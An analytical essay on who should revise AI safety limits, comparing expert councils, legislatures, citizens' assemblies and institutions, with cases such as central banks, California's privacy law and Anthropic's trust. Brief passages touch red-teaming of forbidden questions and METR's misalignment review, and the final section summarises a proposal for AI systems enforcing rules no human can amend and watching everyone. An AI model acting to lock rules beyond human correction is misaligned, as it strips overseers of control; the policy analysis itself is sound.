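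An independent judge would still need a test, and passing it can be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers to ten forbidden questions. None of them succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits after the first result would have done so too early, even if everyone had acted honestly.

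Repeated applications make at least one such error more likely. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts inadequate safeguards 5 per cent of the time and developers apply twice a year. If their safeguards are never adequate and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval within ten years is 64 per cent. A one-way change rule would help only if the parties could tighten the limit again before someone built a system they could not withdraw.

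Finke considers letting a council of experts decide whether to lift the limit, based on their estimate of the chance that unrestricted AI development would cause a catastrophe over the next 25 years. Governments might reject the council's answer because they weigh mass unemployment against extinction differently or tolerate more risk than the experts do. Narrower questions, such as whether researchers had solved a list of specified safety problems, would have answers that are easier to check, but somebody would have to decide beforehand that solving those problems was enough to lift the limit. In Finke's proposal, the new organisation proposes the conditions, the governments must accept them, and the organisation then judges whether the parties have met them. A government that distrusted the organisation's judgement could still refuse the conditions, and the limit might expire before the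 parties agreed on who could lift it.

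## The case for giving the power of revision to expert bodies

Whoever revises an AI safety rule has to answer technical questions, such as whether a test still detects a dangerous ability. Some people conclude that experts who can answer these questions should have the power to change the rule. A legislature would set the aim and leave thresholds, tests and exemptions to a standing council of specialists whom neither the next government nor the developers could easily remove.

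### Competence, speed and protection from elections

An expert body can act much faster than a legislature. An ordinary California bill to close the gap in SB 53 would take effect about 18 months after the hack that revealed it. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut interest rates twice in 12 days at the start of the pandemic in March 2020, without waiting for a scheduled meeting.

Better judgement also makes the council's votes much more reliable. Suppose specialists on the nine-member council back a needed correction with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8, and a harmful loosening with probability 0.2 instead of 0.4. With a seven-of-nine threshold, they pass a needed correction in 95 per cent of years instead of 74 per cent, and the 30-year risk of a harmful loosening falls from 53 per cent to about 1 per cent. That is about as safe as requiring unanimity from the less able members,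 without the long wait for corrections that unanimity would cause.

This gain depends on the specialists making different mistakes, but people who trained in the same departments and rely on the same tests may make the same ones. If a misleading test result raises each member's chance of supporting a harmful loosening to 0.8 in one year out of ten, the 30-year risk rises to 90 per cent, close to the ordinary council's 95 per cent under occasional lobbying.

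Three protections are meant to keep elections from deciding what experts conclude, and the Federal Reserve has all of them. Its governors serve 14-year terms, it pays its expenses from its own income rather than asking Congress for money, and the law lets a president remove a governor only for cause.

The economist Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. People then expect lower inflation and set wages and prices accordingly, but the banker does too little to steady the economy after a shock. A safety council chosen for its caution might similarly deter developers from building data centres in the hope of winning an exemption, but it would also block some harmless medical models.

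### Horn and Shepsle's trade-off

Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle described the drawback of protecting agencies from political interference in a 1989 commentary in the *Virginia Law Review*. Legislators who pass a law make a bargain with the groups that supported it. A later legislature can undo that bargain, or the agency can use its discretion to pursue its own aims. Long terms and a protected budget make it harder for later politicians to interfere, but they also weaken the original legislators' control over the agency, so it can more easily depart from the bargain.

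Suppose a training limit has these yearly chances of failing, which are invented for illustration:

| Shielding | Later legislature undoes the limit | Agency abandons it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Moderate | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| Heavy | 1% | 8% | 9% |

Moderate shielding is best if a reversal by the legislature and a departure by the agency do equal damage. Heavy shielding becomes best once a reversal does more than about 1.7 times as much damage as a departure. The damage also depends on how long each failure lasts. Legislators can quickly rein in an unshielded agency, but they may have to wait years for a shielded agency's members to retire.

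### The evidence from central banks

Central banks offer the best test of whether protecting expert bodies from political control works, because many countries have protected them to different degrees and published inflation figures for decades. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 per cent in Germany and Switzerland, whose central banks were the most independent, and between 7 and 9 per cent in Spain, New Zealand and Italy, whose banks were among the least independent. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relation to independence, so lower inflation did not seem to make either worse.

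Sixteen countries are too few to establish the cause. The economist Adam Posen argued that a financial industry strongly opposed to inflation could produce both an independent central bank and low inflation. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) pooled the results of 59 studies and found a bias towards publishing significant results, but some effect of independence remained after they corrected for it.

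A central bank's independence in law can differ widely from its independence in practice. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) studied up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. They scored central banks' charters on 16 features, including the governor's term, the grounds for dismissal and limits on lending to the government. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was higher where governors left office more often. The influence probably runs both ways, since high inflation can also lead to a governor losing the job.

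Turkey is a recent example of the gap between legal and actual independence. A 2001 law made its central bank independent, but President Erdoğan dismissed three governors between 2019 and 2021, one of them two days after an interest-rate rise. Official inflation passed 85 per cent in 2022. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2008) found that reforms strengthening legal independence lowered inflation most in countries with moderate checks on their rulers. Rulers who faced weak checks could ignore the reforms, while countries with strong checks had less need for them.

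Even a central bank with strong legal protection can give in to political pressure. Thomas Drechsel (2024) estimated the effects of such pressure using records of meetings between US presidents and Federal Reserve officials, together with the history of Richard Nixon's pressure on the Fed's chair before the 1972 election. He found that political pressure raised prices persistently and did not increase output.

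### No monthly figure for catastrophic risk

A central bank's critics can check its work every month, when statisticians publish the inflation rate. Catastrophic risk from AI has no agreed measure, and a quiet period gives the public only weak evidence that a safety council is careful. Suppose a careful council keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, while a careless one lets it rise to 1 per cent. The careful council has about a 99 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, but the careless one still has about a 90 per cent chance.

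This makes it hard to divide the work as Britain does with monetary policy. The British government sets a 2 per cent inflation target and the Bank of England chooses interest rates to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter. A parliament could set a maximum chance of catastrophe for an AI council, but the council, like the expert council that Finke considers, would have to estimate that chance itself.

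Drug and device regulation is a closer precedent, because regulators judge dangers before anyone is hurt. Rost rates accountability as strong in the FDA's system for medical devices that contain AI. Manufacturers must submit evidence, advisory committees debate in public, and the agency can order recalls. But FDA reviewers can still assess most of these devices because they do narrow tasks. Rost expects oversight to weaken as AI systems become harder for their overseers to evaluate. With only six cases, Rost cannot tell how much of the weakness in frontier AI oversight comes from this difficulty in evaluating the systems and how much from poorly designed institutions.

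### Who can dismiss the experts

Members of most American agencies are no longer protected from dismissal. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. A president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump fired both Democrats on the five-member commission in March 2025, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

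On 29 June 2026 the court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled the 1935 decision. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* explains that Congress can no longer give this protection to the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. Presidents can therefore dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The decision surprised few lawyers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the court had already issued emergency rulings letting Trump remove members of the agencies for labour relations, civil service appeals and consumer product safety.

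The Federal Reserve is the exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the court did not let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor. The National Constitution Center notes that Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both majority opinions.

A new AI commission that licensed models or punished violations would probably count as exercising executive power, so a president could dismiss all its members on the first day in office, even if Congress had given them 14-year terms. At the Federal Reserve, where one of seven terms ends every two years, a president can normally count on only two vacancies in four years. Congress could still require an AI commission to publish its evidence before loosening a rule, and let courts strike down changes that the evidence did not support. These requirements would apply to anyone the president appointed, but they would also slow needed corrections.

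An international regime cannot rely on independent national regulators. Chinese regulators work within a system led by the Communist Party, and the Chinese government is unlikely to accept a body that could overrule it. China does accept some international inspections of its civil nuclear industry, so competent national officials and outside inspectors may be a more realistic aim there than independent regulators.

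### The redirected AI institutes

The British and American institutes for testing advanced AI models had less protection than the FTC, because no statute had created them. Each government launched its own AI safety institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK body the AI Security Institute. The renamed institute would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

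In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to work with industry on voluntary standards, test for security risks and assess foreign AI systems. He also told it to guard against what the administration considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

Neither change ended the testing, and the new priorities included several of the dangers that worry safety researchers most. An elected government may also reasonably set priorities for a body it funds. But in each case a single minister redirected the institute within 20 months of its launch. Neither institute controlled a binding rule, but if one had, a minister could have changed how it used that power without asking the legislature.

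### Who can amend Anthropic's trust

Some developers have put guardians into their corporate structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors balance profit against a public purpose. Anthropic explains that this form does not make directors accountable to the public, so it added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special share, Class T, that lets them elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the number of directors they could elect was to grow over time.

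Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that originally let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier version of the company's charter, found that one route required separate majorities of the founders' shares and of an early class of investors' shares. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that still treated the investors' power of termination as a main difference between Anthropic's structure and OpenAI's.

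In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) wrote that the September 2026 charter contained no such override. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shares. But Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, and loops presumed that the agreement let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

Anthropic then changed the structure again for its stock market listing in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gives the founders' company 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report, describe further details. The main powers are:

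| Decision | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Choosing trustees | The existing trustees |
| Electing and removing four of seven directors | The trust, with a check on one "designated" director |
| Electing the other three directors | The founders, if a majority of them agree |
| Refusing the trust's choice of designated director, or its removal of that director without cause | A board committee, which then sends the decision to an employee vote |
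| Daily management and strategy | The company's executives and board, not the trust |

The designated director holds only one of seven seats, but would have the deciding vote if the trust's other three directors disagreed with the founders' three. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the committee that can refuse the trust's choice. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. So although the trustees choose their own successors, people inside the company can limit how the trustees use their most important power.

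The trust is also less of an expert body than its purpose suggests. The S-1 describes a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In late October its four members were a global health leader, a former Federal Reserve chair, a national security specialist and a physicist. Mowshowitz calls it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trust can influence a revision of Anthropic's safety rules by giving advice and choosing directors, but it does not run the company.

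Anthropic's structure protects directors from ordinary shareholders, and its non-voting shares go mainly to business partners. But those partners may still have influence through contracts the company depends on. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google bought about $10 billion of stock around the listing and Broadcom about $1 billion, and both also supply or finance Anthropic's computing.

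Even if the Class T share went to someone indifferent to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. Experts told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the company has wide leeway in how it measures that benefit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Any guardian without an agreed measure of success, including an AI council, can fail for a long time before anyone can prove it.

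### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI now let outside experts examine their work from within, but these experts cannot change the rules. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

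OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) sets out agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes METR's position look stronger than it is. A bank examiner has legal powers to demand records, and the regulator can punish the bank, whereas METR's access depends on an agreement with the company.

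A reviewer can still publish a critical verdict when some of the evidence is redacted. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR disclosed that examples withheld from the public had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though outsiders could not check those examples.

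### Expertise inside the regulated firms

Critics of expert bodies object that most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. A council might miss errors without them, but if it hired them, it might see the rules as the companies do. Even with long terms, its members might also hope to return to industry at much higher pay.

Conflict rules can bar members from owning shares in AI companies or voting on a former employer's application. Cooling-off periods can make members wait before joining a company they oversaw. In the United States, a senior examiner who has recently overseen a bank must wait a year before working for it. The same wait would be harder on members of an AI body, because their field changes within months. Paying them during that year would make the rule less likely to deter good candidates.

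Public funding can remove a more direct conflict of interest, and an experiment in India shows how much that might matter. Companies in Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change this for a random group of industrial plants. The researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so funding alone may not explain the result. Pollution is also far easier to remeasure than catastrophic risk.

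Governments could also set up several competing bodies, so that no single group of experts controls the evidence. Whether this helps depends on how many of them must approve a system. Suppose three bodies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system. The chance of a wrong approval rises to 27 per cent if a developer can apply to all three and needs only one approval, but falls to 0.1 per cent if it needs all three. However, if each body has an independent 80 per cent chance of approving a safe system, all three will approve it only 51 per cent of the time.

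## The case for leaving revision to elected bodies and the public

Even an honest and fully competent expert council would have to decide how much danger people should accept, and it could not do so from technical knowledge alone. Suppose specialists agree that raising a training limit would allow medical models that save 150 lives a year. It would also add a yearly chance of one in 10,000 of a catastrophe that kills a million people, which is 100 expected deaths a year. Someone who counts only expected deaths would raise the limit, but someone else might refuse because a society recovers more easily from scattered deaths than from a million at once. Better figures would not resolve this disagreement, because both people already accept the specialists' figures.

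### Who should decide when people disagree

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gave the best-known argument for settling such disagreements by majority vote. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999) and later work, he starts from the fact that informed people of good will disagree about justice and have no agreed test of who is right, yet still need a common decision. He argues that majority voting gives each person's view the most weight it can have while counting everyone's view equally. Handing the decision to judges doesn't avoid voting, because judges also disagree and then decide by majority among themselves, as a nine-member safety council would.

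Waldron also rejects the comparison with Ulysses, who knew in advance that the Sirens' song would make him ask to be untied. Citizens usually disagree about a rule on the day they entrench it. Entrenchment then keeps the winning side's rule in place, even if most people later change their minds for good reasons.

He argued mainly against judges overruling legislatures on questions of rights, and he assumed a country with working elections. His argument applies well to how much risk is acceptable but not to questions of fact, since a vote cannot make an unreliable test reliable. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* divides the work accordingly. Ordinary people would decide in advance how much risk to bear and what officials may do in an emergency, and would later review whether officials had followed those decisions. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because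 that work requires speed and sometimes secrecy.

That division is hard to maintain in practice. The figure of one in 10,000 is partly a guess, and specialists who wanted the limit raised could choose favourable assumptions and present the result as a finding. Majority rule also treats only voters as equals, while foreigners, children and people not yet born would share the risk without a vote.

Public consent may also help a rule survive. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 17 of them Nobel laureates, called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act on AI. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore objects that their statement mentions society only as a beneficiary. A developer that wants to repeal a rule can easily describe it as the project of a small elite, but this is harder if millions of people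 voted for it.

### From ordinary laws to citizens' assemblies

The simplest arrangement is ordinary legislation, as with SB 53, which stays the same until legislators pass a bill to change it. Legislators can also let an agency write the rules but require their own approval before a change takes effect. The British Parliament has to approve many of the regulations ministers make, but the House of Commons went more than 40 years after 1979 without rejecting one. Ministers sometimes withdraw a measure they expect to lose, so the power has some effect, but approval can easily become a formality. A referendum gives voters the final decision, though normally they can only accept or reject wording that somebody else chose.

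A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people who hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. Organisers usually post invitations to many people chosen at random, then select members from the volunteers so that the group resembles the population (*City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, 2025).

Denmark tried something similar with genetic engineering in 1987. The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, assembled a panel of lay people to question experts and write a report. For such panels, the board advertised in newspapers and picked about 15 people from the replies, according to the American researcher Richard Sclove. It aimed for a cross-section of the public without a special interest in the subject. After the panel objected to the genetic engineering of animals, parliament excluded that work from the country's first biotechnology research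 programme.

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate had less influence. Its organisers found 150 members by dialling random telephone numbers, and in 2020 the members recommended 149 measures. President Macron had promised to pass these on "without filter", but he rejected three immediately, and his government weakened or dropped many others. The members later gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for its response.

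Most assemblies can only advise. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) explains that in Ireland a parliamentary committee considers an assembly's report, and that governments may have to give reasons for rejecting recommendations. California has committed to less on AI, saying only that the results of its consultation programme, Engaged California, will help guide policy. The programme has been open to every resident since May 2026, so participants may not be representative of the population. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants most strongly supported making AI companies answer for harm, limiting the effects of AI's use of resources, and setting rules for its safe use.

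*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) describes a related danger in North Carolina's plans for its own AI systems, where published inventories and roadmaps may build trust before people have any binding way to challenge a decision. A consultation that does not bind the government could have the same effect.

### California's 2020 privacy initiative

California's voters have tried to make a technology law easy to strengthen and hard to weaken. The state's 2018 privacy act was an ordinary statute that legislators could amend freely, and in 2019 they considered many bills to change it. Campaigners responded with Proposition 24, which was meant to make it "much harder to weaken privacy" and passed in November 2020 with 56 per cent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)*.

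Under California's constitution, legislators need voters' approval to amend an initiative, unless the initiative itself lets them act alone. Proposition 24, *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020*, allows amendments by a majority of the members of each house if they are consistent with the act's purposes and further them. Those purposes include "giving attention to the impact on business and innovation", but amendments must not "compromise or weaken consumer privacy". The rule therefore allows change in only one direction, based on an amendment's effect, and requires the same majority for every permitted amendment.

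If somebody sues, a court must decide whether an amendment furthers the initiative's purposes. The leading case, *Amwest Surety Ins. Co. v. Wilson* (George, 1995), concerns Proposition 103, a 1988 initiative that cut many insurance rates by at least 20 per cent and made later increases subject to a state commissioner's approval. It too let legislators amend it only to further its purposes. In 1990 both houses voted unanimously to exempt surety insurance, which pays out if, for example, a builder fails to finish a job. Under the California Supreme Court's test, judges presume that legislators acted within their authority and uphold the amendment if "by any reasonable construction" it furthers the initiative's purposes. They may look for those purposes in the whole measure, its history and the ballot arguments.

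The exemption failed even this generous test. Legislators had called it a clarification, but the initiative already clearly covered surety insurance. An insurer argued that surety rates were reasonable and that the exemption would free the commissioner to concentrate on other insurance. George answered that the voters had wanted advance approval for nearly all types of insurance and had accepted the extra work. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that defends the initiative, attributes the exemption to intense lobbying by surety and credit insurers. If so, these insurers had persuaded every legislator who voted, and only the court stopped the exemption.

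Under the same test, a court would easily uphold the California Legislature's *SB 1223*, which added data about people's brain activity to the privacy law's list of sensitive information. It would probably strike down a bill that exempted AI developers from requests to delete personal data. A bill that replaced yearly audits with continuous monitoring would be harder to judge because it might strengthen or weaken privacy. Judges who give legislators the benefit of the doubt would probably let it stand. The test is therefore better at stopping crude exemptions than technical changes whose effects only specialists can predict.

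### How the privacy agency revised its draft rules

Proposition 24 also created the California Privacy Protection Agency and required it to write regulations, including some on automated decisions. The agency published a draft in July 2024 and began formal rulemaking that November. The draft covered technology that replaced or substantially facilitated human decisions, so it could have applied to a program that scored job applicants for a manager who made the final choice.

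In February 2025, 18 California legislators wrote to the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) on official letterhead to object to its AI rule. The *Legislative Letter to CPPA* (2025) warned the agency against "operating in a vacuum" and cited first-year costs of $3.5 billion and 98,000 initial job losses. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025) reported that the lead signer, Jacqui Irwin, confirmed that the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had drafted the letter. That makes the letter a less clear case than it first appeared of elected representatives restraining an unelected agency.

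Criticism also came from outside industry. Alastair Mactaggart, who had led the campaign for Proposition 24 and was by then on the agency's board, thought the draft went too far. Wilson Sonsini's *CPPA Board Grapples with Public Concerns* (2025) describes a contentious meeting on 4 April at which he took up concerns from 630 public comments totalling 1,664 pages. He later argued that an employer might need a risk assessment just to track office attendance from ID swipes, according to the law firm's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025).

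On 15 April, nearly 30 unions, privacy groups and digital rights groups urged the board to continue. They argued in EPIC's *CCPA Open Letter* (2025) that the state's voters had directed the agency to write these rules and given it democratic authority. KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side* reported that about a week later Governor Newsom asked the board to scale the rules back, warning of "significant unintended consequences". He too cited Proposition 24, which those voters had passed, but argued that the agency was exceeding its mandate.

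In May the board voted unanimously to weaken the draft. LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules* reported that the new version no longer covered advertising based on people's online behaviour and left out the phrase "artificial intelligence". Staff estimated that first-year compliance costs would fall from $834 million to $143 million, and that 90 per cent of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. EPIC's *Californians Deserve Better Than Newsom's DOGE But Better* said the agency also removed decisions about insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the draft's scope.

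Labour and consumer groups called the new draft a retreat, but staff concluded that it "strikes an appropriate balance" (National Law Review's *California Privacy Regulator Moves to Finalize Long-Awaited CCPA Regulations*). The board adopted the rules by five votes to none on 24 July (IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*). They now apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making (quoted in Morgan Lewis' *CPPA Board Finalizes New Rules on ADMT, Cybersecurity Audits, and Risk Assessments*, 2025). Critics fear that a company could avoid the rules by having an employee nominally review the technology's decisions.

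Industry clearly pushed for these changes and got many of them. Businesses and their associations had submitted 90 per cent of the early comments, and two of the agency's leaders with a pro-consumer reputation had recently left. Whether this was capture is less clear. Proposition 24 itself directs the agency to consider the effect on business. The final rules still require companies to analyse the risks of new high-risk uses and let people appeal major automated decisions, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. CalChamber (2025) still objected that the rules would seriously harm the state's economy and that the board had ignored its critics.

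The case weakens the claim that elected politicians will protect a safety rule from industry, because much of the pressure to loosen this rule came through elected politicians. Voters had restricted the legislature's power to amend the statute, but the restriction did not cover the agency's regulations. The elected officials who appoint the board's members can also remove them at will. An AI safety law could apply the purpose test to regulations as well, but an agency could still weaken a draft before it took effect, as this agency did.

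### Would voters be stricter than experts?

AP-NORC, an American polling centre, interviewed 2,140 adults in September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. Among Democrats, 76 per cent thought development was too quick, as did 54 per cent of Republicans. If legislators simply followed public opinion on the pace of AI development, they would rarely loosen a limit.

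But the question was about AI in general, and someone who wants slower progress may still want a particular medical model. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of how people would judge specific proposals. Public opinion may also have little effect on elections. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party when asked which would handle AI better. Someone who trusts neither party has no obvious way to punish one for weakening a rule.

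When the Pew Research Center surveyed AI experts and the public in 2024, 56 per cent of experts and 17 per cent of the public expected AI to benefit the United States over the next 20 years. Yet more than half of each group worried that the government would regulate AI too little, so experts do not clearly want weaker rules. Voters probably want stricter limits on the overall pace of AI, but experts might be stricter about an obscure exemption that few voters would notice.

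### Inattention, money and short terms

The public pays little attention to safety rules between crises, as with SB 53 before the July 2026 hack. Defenders of elected control reply that inattention does less harm if the existing limit stays in force until someone wins a vote to loosen it. That requirement helps against open repeal but not against drift, in which a rule weakens without a vote.

Campaign money is a more serious problem for referendums. Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, which was on the same ballot as Proposition 24 and let them avoid treating their drivers as employees. It passed, and it entrenched their exemption because legislators can amend it only with a seven-eighths vote in each house. Heavy spending does not always succeed, and Proposition 103 passed in 1988 even though insurers spent more than $60 million opposing it. But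 AI companies and investors already spend on elections, and a campaign that reaches every voter can persuade many of them at once.

Elected officials also have short terms, and the benefits of a looser limit may arrive long before the harm. If loosening a limit creates a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, a legislator who serves two more years has a 98 per cent chance of leaving office before one occurs. For an expert with a 14-year term, the chance is still 87 per cent, so longer terms solve only a small part of the problem. Requiring a second vote after the next election would at least give voters a chance to object.

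### Global rules without a global electorate

No electorate could revise a worldwide AI limit. In the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose a global citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt that succeeds only if every hunter cooperates. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag but will leave to chase a hare if he expects the others to leave. Countries likewise need assurance that their rivals are holding back, which evaluators who work for AI companies cannot give a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want a witness that all sides find credible.

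In her other essay, Landemore proposes starting with a consultation through AI chatbots, which already reach about a billion people. Online discussions and national assemblies would follow, and a global assembly could then revise the results. She admits that chatbots might distort people's views when summarising them, and that no court could enforce the outcome. She compares the outcome's force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Another campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, wants to make assemblies part of international AI governance.

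Such an assembly could tell governments what risks people are willing to accept, but it could not stop the United States and China from agreeing to loosen a treaty. It would also need the Chinese government's permission to recruit members in China, and those members might not feel free to contradict their government.

### Experts propose, elected bodies approve

Some of these weaknesses matter less if experts and elected bodies share the power to change the rules. A council of specialists could tighten a training limit on its own, but only the council could propose loosening one, and the legislature would then have to approve the change. California's Proposition 103 has a similar arrangement. Legislators can amend it by a two-thirds vote if the amendment furthers its purposes, but voters must approve any other change.

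In the United States, such a scheme would also limit the president's new power over agencies. A president who replaced an AI commission's members could get them to propose a higher limit within days, but the change would have no effect until Congress approved it by law. This requirement would ease Horn and Shepsle's trade-off, because even a commission with strong protection from politicians could not abandon the limit alone. Congress could still repeal the whole scheme by an ordinary law.

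The drawback is delay, especially for harmless products such as the blocked medical models. Congress could reduce it by guaranteeing a vote within 60 days with no amendments allowed, much as it has done for trade agreements. Banning amendments would also stop lobbyists from adding exemptions, though it would give the council control of the agenda.

How much protection the second vote adds depends on where legislators get their information. In the earlier voting model, a misleading test result in one year out of ten gave an expert council a 90 per cent chance of passing at least one harmful loosening in 30 years. If legislators independently approved 40 per cent of the harmful proposals that reached them, the risk would fall to 59 per cent, and if they approved only 10 per cent, it would fall to 20 per cent. But if the same test result misled legislators into approving 90 per cent of these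 proposals, the risk would still be about 87 per cent. Legislators would therefore need to hear from the council's dissenting members and from evaluators who had run different tests.

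## The case for and against AI systems that enforce rules no human can amend

If experts and legislators share the power to revise a rule, enough of them can still agree to loosen it. The most radical proposal takes that power away from everyone. People would write the rule once, then assign AI systems to enforce it and give them enough force to stop anyone from changing it, including the people who wrote it.

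*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the fullest account of how this might work. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that, with AGI, people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, whether that goal is a ban on certain weapons or reverence for one religion.

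### How a rule could become permanent

Written rules become harder to apply over time because they record so little of what their writers meant. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a rule in an AI system that has discussed many kinds of edge cases with the people who wrote it and can judge new cases as they would have. Engineers could keep several copies of the system and correct any that differed from the majority. If each copy of a digit has a one-in-1,000 chance of damage between checks, independently of the others, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of nine about once in eight trillion. The copies would have to be in different places, since one earthquake could destroy everything in a building.

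The institution also needs staff who carry out the rule faithfully. Human officials have other aims, such as status or survival, but AI systems could do all the work the institution depends on. In a hard case, the institution could ask a fresh copy of the original AI system to decide, since that copy's views would have had no time to change. It could also put the case to several copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and follow the majority.

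Voting among copies removes only random errors. If nine copies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a case, the majority is wrong about 0.09 per cent of the time. But if the designers misunderstood the rule when they built the original, every copy has the same misunderstanding, and voting cannot correct it.

AI systems might also change their values as they learn about a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution worried enough about this could avoid the arguments or discoveries that might cause such a change. At the extreme, it could halt progress in philosophy or technology altogether. That would protect the rule but leave everyone living under it far worse off.

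Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. Governments have fallen to invaders, their own soldiers and succession disputes. The argument assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. Its AI forces would not join a coup, and only a global disaster could destroy all its copies. The institution would need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution or escaping into space.

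The institution could even assign an AI system to watch each person, though Finnveden and colleagues doubt this would be necessary. By their figures, about $10 an hour in 2022 bought computing power probably comparable to that of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output. But they also cite estimates that the price of computation has fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade. Ten years at those rates would cut the cost to between $2 trillion and $120 trillion a year.

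"AGI and Lock-in" presents the arguments about storage and outside threats as solid, and the argument that AI systems would stay faithful to the rule as less certain. Its most confident claim is that stability could last millions of years on Earth, because that is compatible with complete stagnation. The paper argues only that such institutions are feasible, perhaps some time after AGI arrives, not that anyone will build one.

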